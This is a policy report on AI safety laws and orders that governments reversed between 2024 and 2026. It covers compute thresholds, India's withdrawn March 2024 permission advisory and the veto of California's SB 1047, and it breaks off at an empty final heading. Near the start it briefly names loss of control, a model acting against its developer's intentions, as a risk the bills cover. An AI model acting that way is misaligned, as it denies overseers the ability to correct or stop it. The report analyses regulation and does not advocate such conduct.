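# AI safety rules that governments withdrew, weakened or vetoed, and what makes such rules last

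## What AI oversight rules ask for, and how governments undo them

AI oversight rules are the laws, executive orders, regulations and official guidelines by which governments try to limit the dangers of AI. The most ambitious concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the few companies that develop them. These companies, usually called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments began writing rules for frontier models in earnest in 2023. In October of that year, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made developers of the largest models report to the federal government. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader law, came into force in August 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, governments in Asia, Europe and North America withdrew, vetoed, weakened, delayed or repealed several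 of the best-known measures, often after companies and investors had objected. In this report, a reversal is any act by which a government undoes or weakens a rule.

### Frontier models and why governments single them out

The word "frontier" has no agreed definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the competing ones. Some compare a model with the best models of the day, so the category changes as models improve. Others are based on capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, so a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. A few critics regard the whole category as hype. Governments writing binding rules have mostly preferred to measure the computation used in training, because a developer knows that number, at least roughly, before training starts.

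AI safety rules address fairly specific risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine bills, codes and voluntary schemes. Every US state bill in the comparison covers models that help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that carry out cyberattacks or other serious crimes with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, when a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The American laws use "catastrophic" only for very large harms, which in the recent laws means roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

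These fears concern frontier models more than ordinary software because one model has so many uses. A model that finds security flaws for a program's maintainers finds them equally well for an attacker. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 over this problem, after the model had reportedly identified thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. Focusing on frontier models is also practical, because only a handful of firms can pay for training at the largest scale, so a rule aimed at them affects almost no other software companies.

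### The compute threshold, with an example

A compute threshold expresses the AI frontier as a number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some measurable quantity gets more scrutiny. The usual quantity is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training, and the usual value in the United States is 10^26. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform that many.

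Developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train a model, so most public figures are estimates that the research institute Epoch AI makes from hardware, training time or test scores. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in Epoch AI's database to cross the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3 and about 5 × 10^26 for its successor, Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) fall below the American threshold but exceed the European one of 10^25.

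Estimates are less certain for models near the threshold. Epoch's central guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but its plausible range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the published counts disagree. One Epoch list gives 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, while CSIS, citing Epoch's tracking as of May 2026, names it with Grok 3 and Grok 4 as one of only three models above. Such a gap is not very surprising, since Epoch's estimates from test scores miss the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. Mythos is not among the three, presumably because nobody outside Anthropic could estimate its size. Officials who want to enforce the threshold therefore depend heavily on what developers disclose.

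Training compute is also an unreliable proxy for danger. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to heavier post-training, in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from bulk text. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that using more computation when answering can also reduce the training needed. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. The threshold also covers more models every year. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

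Legislators have supplemented compute thresholds in various ways. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, added a training cost threshold of $100 million. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU lets its AI Office designate individual models that fall below its threshold. The thresholds were also partly negotiated. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the EU's 10^25 was a middle ground between camps that wanted 10^24 and 10^26.

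### From publishing a plan to asking permission

The lightest common duty is to publish a safety framework, which describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The developer decides most of the content and may black out commercially sensitive parts. Twenty companies voluntarily promised something similar at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. SB 53 made publishing a framework a legal duty in California. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

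Incident reporting happens only after the event, but it requires more of developers, who must tell the authorities by a deadline about things they might prefer to keep quiet. New York allows 72 hours. California and Illinois generally allow 15 days, cut to 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for harm to a person's health or property.

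In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows its own framework or the law. Illinois became the first state to require one every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), although the requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT. People often confuse audits with third-party evaluations, in which outsiders test the model itself for dangerous abilities. A developer with a weak framework can still pass an audit if it follows that framework.

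Under liability rules, the law sets a standard, often a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), and courts can make a developer that falls short pay for the resulting damage. Nobody has to inspect the model beforehand, because the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make the developer careful. SB 1047 relied partly on this idea, as did a September 2026 draft from US Senate negotiators, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

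The heaviest duty is pre-release approval, or licensing, under which a developer needs government permission to release a model. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses three American regulators as templates. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately, the drug regulator oversees a medicine through successive stages of research, and the nuclear regulator requires separate permits to build and run a reactor. In each system the company must show that its product is safe, whereas under liability the injured party usually has to show that the company was careless.

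A government can also require approval informally, using other powers to hold up a release without a licensing law. The US government came close to this on June 12, 2026, when it used export controls to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, a duty that fits none of these steps. CSIS found no such "kill switch" in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

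### Who can undo what

How easily a government can drop a duty depends less on the weight of the duty than on the legal form it takes.

An advisory is a notice from a ministry telling companies what it expects. It usually creates no new legal duty, though a company that depends on the ministry's goodwill may treat it as binding. The ministry can replace it in a day without a vote or a hearing. An executive order is the US president's instruction to federal agencies. It reaches private companies only through powers that a statute already grants. Biden's order, for example, relied on a Cold War law on defense production for its reporting requirement. The next president can cancel an executive order with a signature.

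An agency regulation is harder to undo, but the agency needs authority from the legislature to issue one. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law before a US agency could license AI models. An agency must normally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, both to adopt a regulation and to repeal it, and a court can throw out a repeal that lacks good reasons. Congress can also cancel a regulation. Export controls are an important exception because US law frees them from most of this procedure, so the Commerce Department can impose or drop them quickly.

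Only a legislature can amend or repeal a statute. A governor or president can refuse to sign a bill, and can enforce a law weakly once it is enacted, but cannot cancel it. Courts can also block a statute. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law after xAI sued and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

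A code of practice fills in the detail of a statute. The EU AI Act states its duties for the most powerful models in broad terms, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models lists concrete measures that satisfy them. A company can decline to sign the code, and the EU can revise it, but the duties in the Act remain either way.

### Six forms of reversal

A withdrawal happens when the body that issued a measure takes it back, as India's IT ministry did in March 2024 with a demand it had made two weeks earlier. In a veto, one branch of government blocks what another has passed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature approved it, and the bill never became law. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

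Weakening means that a measure survives with fewer duties, smaller penalties or narrower coverage. The threat of a veto can be enough to cause it. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with that of California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the resulting compromise, which adopted much of the Californian text but kept several of New York's own provisions. It can be hard to decide what counts as weakening, because nearly every bill changes on its way through a legislature. SB 53 gained a third-party audit clause in July 2025 and lost it about two months later, before the final vote, so it is debatable whether the clause was ever a rule.

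A postponement keeps the duties in law but moves their start date. The EU did this in July 2026 for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. According to Leaseurope, a trade federation, the start date for stand-alone systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the new date for systems inside other products is August 2, 2028. Colorado's AI law, which also covered high-risk uses and not frontier models, shows how a postponement can turn into a repeal. In August 2025 the state moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the new bill as repealing large parts of the law and delaying the rest. Nobody can be sure that a change is only a postponement until the original duties take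 effect on the new date.

Repeal means that a later government or legislature ends a measure that already has legal force. It differs from withdrawal only in that power has changed hands. President Donald Trump's cancellation of Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, is a clear example. The "diffusion rule", which limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country, is harder to classify. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 and dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Repeal seems the better word because a new president had taken office in between.

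Preemption leaves a lower government's law on the books but takes away its effect. In the United States, a federal statute can preempt state laws but an executive order alone cannot, so the order Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes. Congress had already refused twice in one year to preempt those laws, the first time in a 99–1 Senate vote, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Preemption need not mean less regulation overall. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have overridden state laws but given the federal government the power to block unsafe models. By contrast, a safety group criticized a House draft, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026),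 for doing too little about advanced AI.

### The cases by date

| Date | Measure | Form of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2024 | India's advisory on AI models | Withdrawal |
| September 29, 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Veto |
| January 20, 2025 | US Executive Order 14110 | Repeal |
| May 13, 2025 | US diffusion rule on AI chips | Repeal |
| July 1, 2025 | US state AI laws (Senate vote) | Preemption, rejected |
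| August 28, 2025 | Colorado's AI Act | Postponement |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Weakening |
| December 11, 2025 | US state AI laws (executive order) | Preemption, attempted |
| March 27, 2026 | New York's RAISE Act | Weakening |
| May 14, 2026 | Colorado's AI Act | Repeal |
| July 27, 2026 | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponement |

This table includes only measures that a government reversed or tried to reverse. It can show how reversals happen, but not how often AI rules fail, because it omits the rules that nobody touched. It also omits many failures, since US states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years and the table leaves out those that died in committee. Some of the measures it does include partly succeeded. SB 53 became law without its audit clause. Illinois kept its audit clause despite what NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls a fierce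 tech lobby, and the EU's 10^25 threshold stayed in force while the high-risk duties were delayed.

Calculating how often these rules fail would require a full list of the frontier rules that governments have proposed since 2023, and some agreement on what belongs in it. The nine texts that CSIS compared are a start, but its researchers chose them for comparison, not as a complete list. Their finding that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones became law rests on six bills, only one of which a governor vetoed.

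## Withdrawing a rule: India's AI advisory of March 2024

The earliest of these reversals happened in India and took two weeks. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's permission before offering unfinished AI models to Indian users. On March 15 it replaced the advisory with one that dropped this requirement. It is odd that the ministry used the lightest instrument, an advisory, to impose a duty as heavy as pre-release approval.

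### From a chatbot's answer to a new advisory

In February 2024 an X user posted a screenshot of a reply from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", and cited his party's Hindu nationalism, crackdown on dissent and violence against religious minorities. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024) recounts that similar questions about other leaders reportedly got no clear answer.

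Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, reacted in less than 12 hours, according to The Wire. He posted that the answer violated the criminal code and Rule 3(1)(b), the part of India's internet rules that lists what platforms must keep users from posting. Google replied that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on politics and current events. In remarks carried by ThePrint's *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI*, Chandrasekhar called the episode "very embarrassing" and said that being under trial and unreliable was no excuse to escape prosecution.

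By then the ministry had turned almost the same words into a rule. The ministry's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), dated March 1, addressed "all intermediaries / platforms" and followed up an advisory of December 2023. It required the government's "explicit permission" to use "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms on the "Indian Internet". Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The ministry did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", set a test for applicants to pass or give itself a deadline for answering them. India held a general election weeks later, with voting from April 19 to June 1.

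Founders and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). Martin Casado of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote "What a travesty", according to CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) quotes start-ups' complaint that only giant corporations could afford the extra testing and the approval process. Others feared a new "license-raj", according to the Internet Governance Project, a reference to the system of industrial permits that India largely dismantled in 1991.

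On March 4 two ministers tried to calm the reaction to the advisory. Chandrasekhar posted that only large platforms would need permission and that the requirement would "not apply to startups". He also described asking for permission as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue, according to Scroll.in's *Only 'large platforms' need Centre's permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said the same day that the advisory was not binding but that companies should not release untested models, as Rediff's *AI Model Testing* reports. These statements narrowed the demand three days after its release, but the ministry had not changed the text.

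The replacement came on March 15, a day before the status reports were due. According to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024), both texts went to the same eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft/LinkedIn, and the Indian social network ShareChat. Neither went to the small start-ups that had protested most loudly.

### What went and what stayed

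| Subject | March 1 | March 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | None |
| Consent pop-up telling users about errors | Suggested | Suggested, or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content made or shared with AI | Platforms must not permit it, under the IT Act and its rules | The same, plus all other laws in force |
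| Bias, discrimination, threats to elections | Platforms must not permit them | The same |
| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | Label, or metadata that can identify the tool, the user or the first originator | Label, or metadata that can identify the tool and any user who alters the content |
| Start | Immediately | Immediately |

The ministry completely removed only the permission requirement and the status report. It also softened its warning about penalties. In the first text, breaking the law "would result in potential penal consequences", and in the second it "could result in consequences" that include prosecution.

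Some summaries misreported other parts of the second advisory. The March 1 text already warned of consequences for platforms "or its users", but IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, and the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan (2024) both reported that the second advisory extended the consequences to users. The law firm's commentary also describes tracing the first originator as a continuing duty. But according to its own comparison of the two texts, and the account that Nordot carried, the new metadata clause is for identifying whoever changes the content.

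In the second text, the ministry withdrew the permission clause but kept most of the advisory and broadened two parts of it. It extended the labeling clause to "further development" on unreliable models. It also widened the ban on unlawful content from the IT Act and its rules to every law in force, a change that AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) calls "expansive to say the least".

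### Why an advisory could not create a license

India's main internet law, the Information Technology Act of 2000, covers intermediaries, meaning companies that receive, store or transmit other people's content. Section 79 protects them from liability for that content. To keep this protection, known as safe harbor, they must exercise due diligence as set out in the IT Rules of 2021. Rule 3(1)(b) requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting certain material, such as impersonation, misinformation and threats to public order. A platform that ignores the rule risks losing safe harbor and having to answer in court for what its users post.

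Since an advisory cannot add to these duties, the ministry needed another legal basis for its permission clause. Sinha pointed out that the March 1 text named none. The Quint (2024) published a similar argument that the ministry may have exceeded its powers under the IT Act. AZB & Partners thought the milder March 15 version was not binding.

It was also unclear whether the rules covered chatbots. The Internet Governance Project noted that the 2021 rules do not explicitly count AI models as intermediaries. A chatbot's developer generates text instead of carrying someone else's, so it fits awkwardly into a law about carriers. Rule 3(1)(b) applies only to intermediaries, and it governs what users may post and contains nothing about permission to launch a product.

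Chandrasekhar tried to get around this with his insurance argument. On his account, the advisory created no new duty and only offered platforms a way to protect themselves from liability they already faced. Sinha replied that it was unclear which law would let the government offer extra protection to platforms that were supposedly breaking the law. If the protection was real, it was also hard to see why start-ups should go without it.

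Ignoring the advisory was still risky. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI Usage by Platforms and Intermediaries* concluded that the March 15 version might be unenforceable, but that officials' wording and later comments suggested they regarded compliance as compulsory. The underlying rules were also being challenged as unconstitutional. datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories* (2024) counted at least 17 petitions, which the courts had gathered before the Delhi High Court.

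### Four accounts of the retreat

The ministry dropped the permission requirement without explanation, according to AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY Advisory on AI Sparks Industry Debate*. Every account of its motives is therefore inferred, mostly from the timing and the two versions of the advisory.

Most commentators attribute the withdrawal to the business backlash. Saraf and Partners write that the backlash forced it, and AZB & Partners, more carefully, write "presumably due to industry concerns". The events fit this explanation, since the ministry dropped the clause that founders and investors had attacked. But a minister had already said on X that start-ups were exempt. The ministry could have written that exemption into the new text and kept the permission clause for Google and Meta. Instead it removed the clause for everyone and, as AZB & Partners note, left it as unclear as before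 who was covered. The large platforms may also have objected in private, but there is no public evidence either way.

Legal weakness better explains why the ministry dropped the permission clause for all platforms. Once the senior minister had called the advisory non-binding, platforms had little reason to apply for permission, and the ministry would have had trouble defending the clause in court. But other clauses with a weak legal basis survived. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan observe that the government's power to trace the originator of a message had previously covered only the largest social media companies, yet the ministry kept a tracing clause addressed to all platforms. The ministry seems to have tolerated weak legal footing where fewer people complained, which supports the backlash explanation. The permission clause was both the most unpopular part of the advisory and the hardest to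 defend, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

Sinha blamed haste and poor drafting. He compared the advisory to a draft national encryption policy that the government published in 2015, soon withdrew, and attributed to a junior officer's mistake. The advisory came about a week after Chandrasekhar's first post about Gemini, and its undefined terms look hurried. However, AZB & Partners cite media reports that it grew out of longer discussions about a planned Digital India Act, and in January the ministry had talked about adding AI duties to the IT Rules. My guess is that the ministry attached a hurried clause to a slower project, but the reports are inconclusive.

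The fourth account is that the advisory was about political speech and had little to do with safety. The Internet Governance Project compared Gemini with Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before, which also gave inaccurate and fabricated answers but drew much less attention. If the worry had been unreliability, Krutrim would have been an obvious target. Chandrasekhar denied that the government was trying to take control. Still, the clauses most useful for policing speech, on unlawful content, bias and elections, all remained after the permission requirement was dropped, and the ministry broadened one of them. Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer, "out of an abundance of caution". The Reuters Institute dates this to a few weeks after the incident but does not show that the advisory caused it.

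The political account best explains what the ministry kept, while the backlash and the legal problems best explain what it gave up. These explanations are compatible, because a government that mainly wanted chatbots to be careful about politics before an election would have lost little by dropping a licensing scheme it could not run. One episode is not enough to establish whether industry pressure explains reversals in general.

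### Agile policy or vague censorship

In *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024), Nachiappan interprets the same events as a success. He argues that issuing and then withdrawing a "startling" advisory showed the agility of a government that wanted the economic benefits of AI and would intervene as problems arose. An analyst at the research firm IDC, quoted by Nordot, also welcomed the change as a step in the right direction. The ministry did repair its rule in two weeks, while a legislature would have needed months to repair a bad statute. But the lack of procedure that allowed this speed had also let the ministry demand licenses in the first place. Nachiappan himself writes that the ministers' clarifications "muddied the waters further".

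Free-speech critics gained less, because the surviving duties were the vague ones. The ministry never explained what counts as bias, or as a threat to "the integrity of the electoral process". AZB & Partners note that each platform has to decide for itself, and a cautious company will tend to block more than the law requires. Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had already told the Reuters Institute that recent amendments to the IT Rules were vague and wide.

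### Was this a frontier safety rule?

By most of the usual criteria, the advisory was not an AI safety rule. It set no compute threshold or capability test, and it applied to any "software(s) or algorithm(s)" as well as large models. It covered deepfakes, unlawful posts, bias and election interference, but did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It was addressed to platforms rather than labs, so it reached OpenAI only through Microsoft.

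The rule would have exempted even a highly capable model if its developer had tested it thoroughly, regardless of the harm it could do if misused, while a small company's buggy translation tool would have needed permission. If "unreliable" instead meant capable of making mistakes, every language model would have needed permission.

The case still belongs in this history because it is a rare example of a government telling companies in writing to get permission before releasing AI models. It also shows how vulnerable such a demand is when no statute supports it. It is poor evidence of how governments treat rules against catastrophic risk, since India had not proposed one. Counting it as a safety rule that business defeated would overstate the number of such defeats.

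### India's policy since the withdrawal

The March 15 advisory stayed in use. The ministry described a later advisory as a continuation of it, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal of Prohibited Content from Platforms*. It was still an open question whether India needed new AI regulation when Mohanty and Sahu (2024) surveyed the debate for Carnegie India that November.

In November 2025 the government published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which set out seven broad principles, rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and advise against a separate AI law for now. In February 2026 the ministry amended the IT Rules to require labels on AI-generated audio and video. This gave legal force to the labeling part of the 2024 advisory, which had lacked it. Neither the guidelines nor the amendment revived the permission requirement.

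Officials have found another way to influence some models before release. The ministry told developers supported by the government's IndiaAI Mission to put their models through stringent stress tests and reduce bias before deployment, with particular care over caste, gender, religion and region, according to Telecom Live's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models*. The government can use its leverage as a funder here without needing a licensing power, but it has no such leverage over foreign labs that take no Indian money.

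The argument over content also continued in the spring of 2026, when the government proposed further changes to the IT Rules. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) called for their immediate withdrawal. The internet freedom advocate Apar Gupta discussed how they would affect free speech and privacy in The Federal's interview *Proposed changes to IT Act for digital content is censorship*.

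## Vetoing a bill: California's SB 1047

SB 1047 got much further than India's permission requirement, which the ministry dropped in two weeks without a vote. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, both chambers of California's legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. By then Wiener had given up several of its stronger provisions. The unusually full public record makes it possible to compare the bill's requirements, its opponents' objections and Newsom's reasons for the veto.

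### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations of computation costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computation, so at first the bill would have covered nothing on the market. A state agency was to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, apart from adjustments for inflation.

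The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a poorly supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

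Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, which is roughly what this report calls a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

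Before release, the bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. The developer would judge that risk without an official's advance approval and answer for the decision afterward. The Assembly committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime because no official would rule in advance.

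The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Firms that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. Other clauses would have protected whistleblowers and set up planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

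Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders.

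Finally, the bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, drawn from the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts on weapons, AI safety and infrastructure security. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The board would have approved the safety guidance and the rules on thresholds and audits written by the state's Government Operations Agency, but it would have had no inspectors of its own.

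### What the amendments had already removed

The bill changed several times between February and August, and some changes made it stricter. An early version exempted developers from most duties for a covered model if they certified, before training, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption in June. It also made outside audits compulsory.

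The August amendments mostly favored developers. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes Wiener as saying that they addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" without granting every request. They replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and abolished the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Combining the committee's June text with the final bill gives this comparison:

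| Subject | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid such a risk |
| Civil penalties | No harm needed | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Deleting a model | A court could order it after harm or an imminent threat | Not mentioned |
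| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million |
| Price lists for access to models | Required | Dropped |

The final bill reduced but did not remove the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The attorney general could no longer fine a company merely for failing to write a protocol, for example, but could still ask a court for an injunction. Ari Kagan, a start-up founder who co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened it, though he still wanted it to pass. The division would have had its own staff to review developers' certifications and accredit auditors. Without it, enforcement would have depended heavily on how much effort the attorney general put into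 AI.

### The votes

The Senate first passed SB 1047 32 to 1 in May, before most of the opposition had formed. The Assembly approved the amended bill on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

Published counts of the August votes differ. LAist reported an Assembly vote of 41–9. Wiener's office announced an Assembly vote of 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and a Senate vote of 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48–16 for the Assembly and 30–9 for the Senate, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy also lists 48 Assembly members in favor. The earlier figures were probably provisional, since California legislators can add votes after a roll call.

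On the later figures, the bill had the support of three quarters of the Senate, enough to override a veto, but was six votes short of an override in the 80-member Assembly. The legislature did not try to override Newsom's veto, and it had not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years.

### The campaign against the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* covers a letter in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, set out the company's objections. OpenAI said it would prefer that Congress, rather than the states, regulate AI safety. Wiener told CalMatters that he agreed and probably would not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted. As he saw it, Congress was paralyzed, so waiting for federal rules meant in practice having no rules.

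Big companies also worked through their associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, all opposed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state from January through June 2024. That sum is a poor measure of what they spent on SB 1047 because it also covers dozens of other policies and leaves out July to September, when the fight was fiercest.

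The most public opponent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. On August 2, the firm replied to a letter in which Wiener had challenged its public statements, writing that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It also hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Kinney co-founded the Sacramento firm Axiom Advisors and ranked 36th on Capitol Weekly's list of the 100 most influential people in state politics. After the veto, Fortune (2024) published remarks in which Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that as a venture capitalist he "clearly" had a bias.

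Start-up founders made the same case to Wiener in person. White and Korte (2024), in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a Politico article, describe a July event at the start-up incubator Y Combinator where founders grilled him. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a surprise appearance to attack the bill, and Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, also opposed it. Few of the founders could have spent $100 million on a training run, so the duties would not have applied directly to most of them. They worried that the rules would discourage large companies from releasing the open models on which start-ups build.

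Members of Congress from Newsom's own party gave the bill's opponents political cover that the companies could not. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and the speaker of the Assembly, and personally urged state lawmakers to vote no. On August 15 she and seven other California Democrats sent the governor a joint letter. According to Roll Call, the others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. In a passage quoted by Roll Call (2024), they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy".

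Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "ill informed". Wiener, the bill's author, wanted her San Francisco seat in Congress, and many observers expected him to compete for it with her daughter Christine. White and Korte report that people widely saw her intervention as an effort to undercut him. Transformer points to money instead, noting that Google was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna.

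Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, also lobbied against the bill. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway rallied the technology industry behind him and gave $200,000 to the campaign, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill. More than half a dozen other technology executives and investors gave over $100,000 each. These donations show who had influence with the governor, but they cannot have been payments for a veto because they came three years before SB 1047.

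### The campaign for the bill

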